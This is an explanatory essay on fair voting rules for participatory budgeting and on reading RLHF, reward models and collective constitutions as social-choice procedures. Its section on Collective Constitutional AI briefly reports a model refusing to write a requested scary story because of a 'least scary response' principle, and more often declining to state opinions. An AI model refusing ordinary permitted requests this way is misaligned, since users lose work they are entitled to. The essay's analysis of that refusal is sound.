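Even when there are many decisions, a minority can lose all of them if majorities settle each one separately. About a third of Massachusetts voters vote Republican, but Flanigan and Volić (2026) point out in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that they can't elect any member of Congress, because they are too spread out to win a district. In larger districts that elect several members, voters can rank candidates, and officials can transfer votes that a winner doesn't need to those voters' next choices. A cohesive group with enough votes for two seats can then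 win about two.

Pooling shares can also help a small group whose project appeals to other people. The 200 speakers of the dying language had a combined share of £2,000, and their school cost £30,000. Under Equal Shares, they could fund it if another 2,800 people approved of it and still had their £10. Equal Shares does not help the speakers if nobody else wants the school.

### What a group can count on

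Voters' tastes usually overlap more than those of the sports fans and the arts lovers, so it is harder to say what a group is entitled to. One standard is extended justified representation, which *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines for approval ballots. It applies whenever the members of a group all approve every project in some set, and the group's share of the electorate is at least as large as the set's share of the budget. At least one member must then approve at least as many funded projects as the set contains.

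The forty arts lovers all approve a set of four projects that costs 40 per cent of the budget, so at least one of them must get four projects they approve. Since they all approve the same projects, all forty do. When tastes differ, a promise to one member can still protect others. If we set that member aside and the remaining voters are still numerous enough to afford some set they all approve, they have a claim of their own.

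The version of Equal Shares that picks the project with the lowest payment per supporter, rather than the highest vote count, meets this standard. The two versions agree when all projects cost the same. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes the method as the only known budgeting rule that meets the standard for approval ballots in polynomial time, which means the time a computer needs to find the winners does not grow exponentially with the size of the election.

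A more demanding standard, the core, also covers groups whose members approve different projects. An outcome is in the core if no group could use its share of the budget to buy a package that every member would prefer to the city's choice. Cyclists, parents and gardeners, for example, might agree on a package of a bike path, a playground and an allotment, although each likes only two of the three.

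When voters value projects to different degrees, sometimes no outcome is in the core. Suppose six voters share a budget that pays for three projects, so any two voters can fund one with their shares. Three voters care only about projects X, Y and Z, and their rankings form a Condorcet cycle. The other three voters' rankings form the same cycle over three different projects. At least one group gets no more than one of its projects, and whichever it gets, two of its members would prefer another and can pay for it.

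Approval ballots don't record degrees of preference. For years nobody knew whether the core could be empty with these ballots when projects cost the same. In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that it is never empty. Earlier results had covered only special cases, such as elections with up to seven kinds of voter.

Under Equal Shares, voters may spend everything they have. In the new proof, each voter has a budget of 1, pays towards winning projects she approves, and keeps a reserve at least as large as her biggest payment. The payments must meet two conditions:

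- No winning project collects more than its price.
- The supporters of any losing project have less than its price in reserve between them.

If we can find such payments, no group can do better. Suppose a group buys a different package. We charge each member her old payment for every winner that stays in the package, and her reserve for every new project she approves. To be better off, she must gain at least one more approved project than she loses, and no payment she saves is larger than her reserve, so she pays at least 1 in total. But by the two conditions, the payments for the projects in the package total less than their combined price, so the group's share of the budget can't cover that price.

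With six sports projects and four arts projects, each sports fan can pay 1/7 towards each of the six and keep 1/7. The sports fans then have about 8.6 left in total, less than the price of 10 for a seventh sports project. Each arts lover can pay 1/5 towards each of the four and keep 1/5, which leaves the arts lovers with 8 in total, also too little for another project. With seven sports projects and three arts projects, each arts lover would have to keep at least 1/4. Together they would have at least 10, enough for a fourth arts project, so that outcome isn't in the core.

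The proof also gives a way to find a core outcome in polynomial time. Becker and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the rule and the proof in a long session of prompting, and that they checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. A separate project has verified the theorem in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, so the result is unusually secure for a preprint only weeks old.

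Real projects have different costs. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) showed that the core can be empty if a voter's satisfaction depends on how much the city spends on projects she approves. It left open whether the core can be empty when voters care only about how many of their approved projects the city funds.

Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, adapted the new method to unequal costs and degrees of preference. On his scale, no project is worth more than 1 to anyone. He gives a short proof that the city can always choose an outcome such that, for any package a group could afford instead, at least one member would gain less than 1 from it. For voters who only count approved projects, gains come in whole numbers, so a gain of less than 1 is no gain. The proof, if it holds up, therefore answers the question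 left open in 2023.

In *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016), Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah began with individuals instead of groups. They considered people who have to settle several issues together. A person's proportional share is the welfare she would get if she decided everything, divided by the number of people. No rule can always give everyone this share, because if two people disagree about a single issue, each person's share is half the welfare of her best result, but one of them may get nothing.

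They therefore proposed weaker standards. Proportionality up to one issue requires only that each person would reach her proportional share if she could change one decision. The round robin share is what a person can be sure of if people take turns deciding an issue and she goes last. Suppose two people face four issues, and one of them values getting her way on these at 8, 6, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 10. Her round robin share is 8, because the other person might decide the issues worth 8 and 4 against her. Taking turns always guarantees each person at least her round robin share, and maximising Nash welfare satisfies or approximates the weaker standards.

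These standards suit two flatmates better than a city. If we treat the ten projects in the city's budget as ten issues, each of the 100 residents has a proportional share of a tenth of a project. Funding one arts project would give each of the forty arts lovers more than that share, though they make up two-fifths of the city.

### Towns that have tried it

Wieliczka, a town in southern Poland, was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. It had a million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects, and 6,586 residents voted on 64 proposals. Each began with about 151 złoty of virtual money. Many shares would have gone unspent, so the count raised them to 313, which was enough to fund 30 projects at a total cost of 995,079 złoty. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) compares the outcome with what the usual rule would have produced from the same ballots:

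| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got none of the projects they approved | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who approved at least two | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of approved projects funded | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from any resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

In the example with sports and arts, Equal Shares satisfied fewer approvals than the usual rule, but in Wieliczka it satisfied about a tenth more approvals. The usual rule ignores cost, so it would have funded four expensive projects with 1,453 votes in total. Equal Shares instead funded eleven others with 2,414 votes in total for the same money. The usual rule would also have left the south of the municipality without any projects.

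In these figures, a flower meadow and a large park each count as one project, which favours a method that funds many small projects. The comparison also assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule. Peters and Skowron, who invented the method, were on the team that made the comparison.

The Swiss city of Aarau followed in June 2023, with a budget of 50,000 francs and 33 proposals to choose from. Each voter could distribute ten points among at least three projects. The city funded 17 projects, ten more than it would have under the usual rule. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the winners came from every district, whereas the usual rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district.

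In September 2023, 2,553 people cast valid votes in Świecie, in northern Poland, and the municipality funded 17 of 22 projects. Half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one project, and if it was unaffordable, their share of the budget could not help pay for anything else. *Świecie 2023* explains that the municipality therefore asked voters to choose at least three projects. The municipality also excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule removed one project, which 14.7 per cent of voters had approved but would have taken 48.2 per cent of the budget.

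*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland among later users. In Winterthur, a committee of 30 to 40 residents distributes 400,000 francs for culture. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a version designed with these residents that combines individual members' choices with the judgments of groups.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted the ballots from 35 votes, comparing Equal Shares with a rule that funds the most popular projects. Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness in the study, with slightly lower total satisfaction. Many cities try to protect minorities by giving each district its own budget, but a district budget can't easily pay for something that a few people in every district want. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) found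 that a proportional rule often makes district budgets unnecessary, and that voters would gain overall from a single city-wide vote.

### What voters call fair, and what they give up

Voters seem to like the results of Equal Shares. One experiment registered in the AEA RCT Registry asked participants to vote on projects and then rate simulated outcomes of the usual rule and Equal Shares for satisfaction, fairness and trustworthiness. Participants in this kind of research have judged Equal Shares fairer and have wanted the money spread across districts and types of project. But they had nothing at stake, and people may think differently when their own favourite gets the most votes and isn't funded.

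Equal Shares can produce that result even when a popular project is a bargain. Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100. Ninety of them want a park that costs 91, and the other ten want a bench that costs 10. The park's supporters have only 90 between them, so they can't afford it, and the city funds the bench. Raising everyone's share slightly would pay for the park as well, but the two projects together cost 101. If the city stops before it overspends, it funds only the bench and leaves 90 unspent.

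Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024), in *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, proposed a remedy that lets voters overspend their shares by a limited amount to support a widely popular project. It did well on several measures in tests on real ballots, but it gives up some proportionality, because when a majority overspends, less money is left for everyone else. That seems acceptable for the park, since ninety people gain it and only the ten bench supporters lose their project.

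Equal Shares is also harder to explain than a count of votes. An outdoor classroom proposed in Wieliczka would have cost 50,000 złoty, and it lost because its supporters had 49,998 złoty left after paying for other projects. To understand the result, its organisers had to learn what those supporters had spent elsewhere, whereas under the usual rule they could have compared their votes with the winners'. Aarau held workshops to explain the method to voters and to people proposing projects.

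Knowing how the method works also gives voters a reason to hide what they want. Another Wieliczka project, a nature trail, cost 100,000 złoty, and its supporters had only 93,900 left. Many of them had also voted for a more popular project to restore green areas, and had spent 40,000 złoty of their shares on it. If a fifth of the people who voted for both had left the green areas project off their ballots, and it had still won, there might have been enough money for the trail too. But if too many supporters of a popular project do this, it loses, just as the lamp did when Omar and Pia both understated what it was worth to them.

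## One language model trained on many people's judgments

A city can divide its budget among many projects, so a minority can get some of what it wants. But a company that trains one language model for everybody has to decide how it will answer each question. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The text includes good and bad answers, so developers train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. If those people disagree, the training has to combine their judgments.

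### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Raters look at two answers at a time and pick the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
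4. They adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

With equal scores, each answer has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. For each comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + e^−d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.13 if the winner was ahead by 2 and 2.13 if it was behind by 2. The computer chooses the scores that minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

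This makes sense if there is one correct ranking and raters sometimes make mistakes. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.4, as if everyone shared the same opinion but picked the wrong answer two times in five. The comparisons and scores would be the same if 60 per cent of raters always preferred A and the rest always preferred B, but the scores would then be settling a disagreement. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can apply a voting rule in this way even when they meant to stay neutral.

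Pooling the comparisons also weights each rater by the number of comparisons they made. The loss adds up comparisons rather than people, so a rater who judges a thousand pairs has ten times the weight of one who judges a hundred, and users who never rate anything have no weight.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In an ideal case, the developers know, for a single question, what share of raters prefer each answer to each of the others, and the reward model can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the reward model then follows the Borda voting rule, ranking answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average share of the votes against the other answers, which ranks answers in the same order as the points system for flags. They trace the main step of the proof to Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician who was working out how to score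 tournaments in 1929.

Suppose we have found the scores with the smallest loss. Changing A's score slightly can't reduce the loss any further. When we raise r(A), the loss changes at a rate proportional to A's average predicted win rate minus its average actual win rate. At the minimum this rate is zero, so the two averages are equal:

Borda(A) = average of σ(r(A) − r(Z)) over all opponents Z

If we also count each answer as tying with itself, we compare every answer with the same set, and the answers' order stays the same. The average on the right then depends only on the answer's own score and rises whenever that score does. So if B has a higher Borda score than A, it must also have a higher reward.

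Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A.

| | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. If we set B's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. These imply that only 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B and that 78 per cent prefer A to C. The true figure is 60 per cent for both, so the errors cancel out in A's average.

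Without C, A would win by 60 per cent to 40. As with the flags, an option that nobody ranks first has changed the winner. Here the language model wrote the options, so which answer wins may depend on which other options it wrote.

B may still be the better answer. The smaller group ranks A last, and the Borda count treats C's place between B and A as a sign that they strongly dislike A. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the Borda count complain that this rewards blandness. Blandness seems a small drawback in an answer about abortion, but a larger one in a poem.

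The fourth step can turn a small lead into a near monopoly. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(s × reward)

where s is the strength of the training. If the three answers were equally likely before, training at a strength of 1 makes the model give B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. At a strength of 10, it gives B 95 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent who prefer A would then hardly ever see it.

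Many developers record only which answer in each pair got more votes, and fit the reward model to those majority labels. This produces a different voting rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks answers by how many of the others they beat. A beats both B and C by 60 per cent to 40, so A wins. But a 51 per cent majority produces the same label as a 99 per cent majority, so the labels don't show how many people disagreed.

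### Rewordings and unanimous preferences

In the example, everyone ranks C just below B, so C could be a clumsier wording of B. If so, A lost because raters saw the same answer in two wordings.

Rewording an answer can change the winner even if raters don't prefer one wording to another. Suppose C is a different answer after all, but the language model writes four versions of A that raters like equally. Each version gets half the votes against the other three and 60 per cent against B and C, for a Borda score of 0.54. B is now compared with A four times and with C only once, so its score falls from 0.7 to 0.52, and A wins. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, and the number of versions is little guide to what people want.

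Developers can merge exact copies, but near copies are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. Four similar answers then share roughly the weight that one would have had. If small differences in wording lead to only small differences in raters' preferences, adding another near copy hardly changes the scores. But someone has to choose a measure of similarity, and that measure may treat two answers that differ only by the word "not" as almost identical.

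A real reward model also can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because it uses one set of parameters for all questions and answers. Sharing parameters lets it score answers that no rater has seen, but it can also lead the model to rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length by a fixed number. Of three answers with 100, 200 and 1,000 words, everyone likes the longest best and the 200-word answer least. With a positive multiplier, the model ranks the two pairs with the largest differences in length correctly, but not the pair of short answers. With a negative multiplier, it ranks only the pair of short answers correctly. The loss is smallest with a positive multiplier, so the 200-word answer scores higher than the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the 100-word answer.

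Real reward models use far more than length. But in 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the problem can arise for a wide range of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Later work extended this to more complex reward models. These proofs construct cases in which unanimity fails, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

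### How much welfare comparisons reveal

Repeated comparisons can show more than the flag ballots did about how much people care, because people choose less consistently when they value two options about equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each person as getting welfare between 0 and 1 from each answer. If A is worth d more to her than B, she picks A with probability σ(βd), where a higher β makes her choices more consistent. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but applied to each person separately instead of to one imaginary average rater.

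In the flag example, Keep was worth 100 to each of 55 voters and nothing to the other 45, and Compromise was worth 90 to everyone. With these values divided by 100 and β set to 10, each of the 55 picks Keep over Compromise only 73 per cent of the time, and the 45 almost never pick it. Compromise therefore wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, whereas it lost by 55 to 45 when voters always picked the option they valued more.

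Hesitation is a limited measure of how much people stand to gain, though, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time. At the same β, someone who gains ten times as much as those 55 voters picks her favourite about 100 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for them. Suppose A is worth 1 to each of 30 people and nothing to the other 70, while B is worth 0.1 to each of the 70 and nothing to the 30. A produces 30 units of welfare and B produces 7, yet B wins 51 per cent of the comparisons.

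Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, which is the highest average welfare the model could have produced divided by the average it does produce, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the welfare they could have had. Even with unlimited raters, if each makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

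when there are many possible answers. For RLHF, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this figure, provided there is no limit on how far training can change the language model.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Little welfare is at risk when people choose almost at random, because their choice probabilities rise nearly in proportion to what they have at stake. As β grows and choices become less random, comparisons look more like ordinary votes, and RLHF's worst case is at least about β, twice the unavoidable level.

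The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, A, B and C, in which almost every comparison includes C. Most people love C, get a little from A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority love B. A and B lose to C nearly every time, but the minority's votes give B a slightly better record, so B gets a higher reward than A. The original model almost never gave C, and the penalty keeps C rare. Training therefore moves nearly all the probability to B, although A would produce far more welfare. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

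That case depends on raters comparing a mix of answers very different from the one the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. To avoid the problem, a developer could start by drawing more of the comparisons from the model's own answers.

### Two answers with the same total

Even exact knowledge of total welfare does not show how that welfare is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so total welfare gives no reason to prefer either. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's welfare, is higher for the first answer, because each pair of people drawn from the two halves contributes a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 rather than 3 × 1 = 3. Maximin also favours the first answer, because its worst-off person gets 2 rather than 1.

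Developers couldn't follow either of these rules with only one comparison per rater. The raters would split evenly between the two answers, just as they would if everyone were indifferent and picked at random.

Two comparisons per rater could separate these cases. Indifferent raters who choose at random each time will contradict themselves half the time when they see the same pair again, while raters with strong opposing preferences almost never will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the kinds of rater and how common each is. Having raters choose the best of three answers can also be enough. Response times may help too, since people tend to decide faster when they care more, though a slow rater may just be reading carefully.

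### Lotteries that nothing beats

The language model doesn't have to give the same answer every time. This is useful when majorities contradict one another, as in Condorcet's example. For instance, 55 per cent of raters might prefer A to B, 65 per cent B to C, and 60 per cent C to A.

A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In this case, the model should give A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. We can check this by comparing the mix with each answer in turn. Against A, the mix gains when the model produces C, which beats A by 20 percentage points, and loses when it produces B, which loses to A by 10. The model produces B twice as often as C, so the gains and losses cancel. The gains and losses also cancel against B and against C.

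Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. Developers train the model against versions of itself, without scores, to find a way of answering that raters prefer at least half the time to any alternative. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, this achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, regardless of how developers choose pairs of answers or how strong the penalty is.

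The proof is short. Let P be the trained model, Q the model with the highest average welfare that the penalty allows, and W(P) and W(Q) their average welfare. The curve σ(βd) is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is β/4. Between d = 0 and d = 1, its average slope is βℓ, where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. It follows that

P's win rate against Q − ½ ≤ β × (W(P)/4 − ℓ × W(Q))

Nothing beats P, so its win rate is at least ½ and the right-hand side can't be negative. W(Q)/W(P) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), the figure in the table. When β is 10, for example, ℓ is about 0.05 and the ratio is at most 5.

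This guarantee concerns average welfare and does not protect a minority. In the example where B won the Borda count, A beats both other answers, so the maximal lottery always selects A, even though 40 per cent of raters rank it last. If the model instead copied a rater drawn at random, as in the random draw for a flag, those raters would get their favourite 40 per cent of the time.

### Protecting the people who fare worst

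In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help whichever type of rater fares worst. It is a form of maximin for groups, and it can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose A is worth 10 to 95 people and 3 to the other five, while B is worth 4 to everyone. Maximin chooses B, so 95 people lose six units each so that five people can gain one each.

A developer could instead maximise the total subject to a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found a convenient way to do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe each option by a list of features and assume a person's welfare from it is a weighted sum of those features. They then summarise everything a model does in one list of numbers, its impact.

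Suppose a model has to choose between two kidney patients. The first would gain four more years of life than the second, but has waited three years less. The difference between the two options, in years of life gained and years waited, is (4, −3). If the model picks the first patient with probability 0.8, that is 0.3 higher than the 0.5 of a coin toss, so its impact is 0.3 × (4, −3), or (1.2, −0.9). A rater who cares equally about a year of life and a year of waiting scores this at 1.2 − 0.9, or 0.3. A rater who cares twice as much about waiting scores it at 1.2 − 1.8, or −0.6, and would have preferred a coin toss. With many decisions, we average the impacts.

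Each person's welfare is now a weighted sum of the same few numbers, so maximising the total, with or without a minimum for each person, is a standard problem that a computer can solve exactly. Setting the minimum at zero ensures that nobody is worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting it as high as possible for everyone gives maximin.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that guaranteeing a minimum is equivalent to maximising a sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. Bentham's dictum, as Mill read it, forbids such extra weight. A developer who guarantees a minimum therefore has to justify counting some people for more than one, perhaps by appealing to a concern for the worst-off like Sen's.

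The researchers tested the method on people's choices about kidney patients, food charity, trolley problems (whom a driverless car should spare in a crash) and a language model's answers. The last set came from 2,387 raters. Maximising total welfare left some of these raters worse off than random choice would have, and so did RLHF. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of raters.

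They also compared the highest possible total with the result of copying a person drawn at random:

| Choices about | Welfare lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% |
| A language model's answers | 26.0% |
| Food charity | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

In theory this loss could be almost total, because a randomly chosen person may ignore a small group with a great deal at stake. The loss was smallest for kidneys, where people mostly agreed about which features matter but differed about how much they matter.

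Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and if raters see the same mix of questions as users, RLHF has the same impact as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. This is compatible with the Borda result, because both follow from the fact that predicted win rates match actual ones on average. Their result applies to a model that picks each option with its predicted probability, while the Borda result applies when training pushes a model towards the single highest-scoring answer.

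The tests have weaknesses. The researchers reduced each of the language model's answers to 15 features, which can't capture everything people care about in a piece of writing. The method also correctly predicted only 60 per cent of individual raters' choices about trolley problems, when guessing would get half right, so its estimates of those people's welfare are unreliable. It correctly predicted 88 per cent of choices about kidneys. Adding the squares of the features, so that an extra year of life could matter less than the one before, raised this to 89 per cent and hardly changed the welfare results.

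"Welfare" also has an odd meaning for the kidney data, where it measures how closely a model's choices match the moral opinions of raters who were not the patients. If many raters think obese patients should wait, that opinion counts against those patients. Dworkin's objection to counting people's preferences about others applies to this data, but much less to a rater choosing an answer to her own question.

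### Giving different people different answers

A company can have its language model answer people differently, so the good can be divided in a way that a national flag can't. It may know a good deal about them from their settings and earlier conversations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type prefers a different answer, and gets a welfare of 1 from that answer and 0 from the other. Average welfare is 0.5 if everybody gets the same answer, or the same random mix. It rises to 1 if everyone gets their favourite, and users then have no need to vote on a shared answer.

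In practice, each person provides too few comparisons to train a separate model for them. Developers can group people instead, but one person may be under 35, a parent and a coffee expert. Covering every combination of 20 such groups could require more than a million models.

Brodkey and colleagues keep one mix of answers and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted average of her groups' mixes, and each comparison she makes adjusts the mixes and weights of all her groups. They prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed mix will be much more popular in any group than the model's answers. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite, and the penalty allows the model to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

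The researchers tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. They gave the computer only one simulated comparison per person, then checked the results against other people's ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with the personalised method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

Serving coffees at random did better than Nash learning for the worst-off group, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised average welfare above the random level but lowered it for several groups. People in this test always chose the coffee they had rated higher. When people choose this way, distortion has no theoretical limit, so the actual losses were far smaller than the worst case.

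In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.07 with personalisation and 1.36 with Nash learning. This evidence is weaker because no real people rated the answers. The coffee test also has a weakness: the researchers chose its groups partly by judgment after looking at some of the data.

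These figures count only what each user gets from her own answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, which can harm the user herself. Answers can also harm other people. Suppose half of a model's users want help with honest product reviews and half want help with fake ones. The help is worth 1 to each user, and each fake review does its readers 1.5 of harm in total. If we count only the users, helping everyone averages 1 per user, and helping only the honest users averages 0.5. Including the harm to readers lowers the first average to 0.25, so refusing to write fake reviews is better.

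For some decisions, personalising the model would move the unfairness elsewhere. If each doctor in a hospital had an assistant that followed that doctor's views about waiting time, whether Ana or Ben got the kidney could depend on who was on duty. To be fair to both patients, the same rule has to apply whichever doctor asks.

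## One set of principles for an AI that acts for many people

A hospital could give all its doctors the same assistant, but someone would then have to choose its rules. The same problem arises with any AI whose actions change something many people share. Suppose an AI runs the dams on a river. It can hold back the spring flood for the farmers or release it for the salmon and the people who fish for them, and either choice affects everyone in the valley. Someone has to decide whose values the AI should learn and how much each person's values should count.

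The dictum rules out counting an engineer's interests for more than a farmer's, but it doesn't specify whom to count. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) include everyone an AI system affects, and want the public to help decide whether to build it at all. They allow that different groups' preferences might deserve different weights at different stages of development, and suggest that a council advised by experts could set the weights democratically. Somebody would still have to decide who sits on the council and how its members vote.

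### Principles from the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public to write principles for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone who had never come across generative AI.

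Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and rules that a chatbot couldn't follow. One rejected rule was that the AI should report illegal activity. An AI that can send emails could follow that rule, so an exercise for that kind of AI would have to put it to a vote.

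The researchers kept the statements with the widest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the list Anthropic already used. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles, or constitution. In this kind of training, a language model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and its judgments replace some of the human raters' choices.

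About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Anthropic's model did better on harmlessness, but the difference was barely significant.

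The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting the political opinions of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model was following the public's wish for impartiality.

Another principle was to choose the least scary response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained with this principle refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. People who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary were probably not thinking of users who ask for scary stories.

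The researchers, not the public, chose the cut-off and the final wording, and Anthropic decided what to do with its own products. In 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3.

### Consensus across opinion groups

If the researchers had simply counted votes, one large group could have chosen the whole list. Instead, a computer program sorted participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score, its group-aware consensus, was the share of the first group who agreed multiplied by the share of the second:

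score = p1 × p2

To get onto the list, a statement needed a score of about 0.723. Suppose three statements receive this support:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement 2 | 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 |
| Statement 3 | 30% | 100% | 55% | 0.30 |

Only the first principle is included. The second is just as popular overall, but the smaller group can block it. The third is left out even though everyone in the smaller group wants it and most participants agree with them. The score therefore lets a minority block other people's principles but not add one of its own.

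*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants would govern everybody. The objection holds for someone who disagrees with most people in both groups. But at this threshold a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group, so a bare majority couldn't impose a principle.

The score also doesn't count each person for one. When the two groups support a statement equally, an extra supporter in the smaller group raises the statement's score nearly twice as much as an extra supporter in the larger one. This is because the researchers multiplied the two groups' averages, which gives the groups equal weight whatever their size. The city budget calculation multiplied individuals' welfare instead, so sixty sports fans still counted for more than forty arts lovers. A minority too small to form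 its own group doesn't get equal weight. If the 200 speakers of the dying language had made up 2 per cent of the participants, the program would probably have placed them in one of the two groups, where they couldn't have blocked anything.

Two of the rejected statements contradicted each other. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Leaving out both is reasonable for a chatbot, which can explain each side's argument. But an AI that runs dams has to act even when the farmers and the anglers disagree. If its principles don't cover the case, its behaviour will depend on whatever else its developers trained it on.

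One alternative is to treat the 95 places on the list like a city budget and let the smaller group fill about 33 of them. This would not ensure that each group gets its share of the AI's decisions. A town can have both a sports ground and a theatre, but an AI with one principle that puts liberty first and another that puts the common good first has to choose whenever they conflict. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. They also gave every principle the same weight, while acknowledging that some probably matter more to people than others.

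### Rankings and ratings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people on particular answers instead of general principles. The participants were in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty requests on subjects where values matter, and explained each ranking.

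OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. That average could mean nearly everyone disagreed with the document occasionally, or that a fifth of people disagreed with it almost always. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

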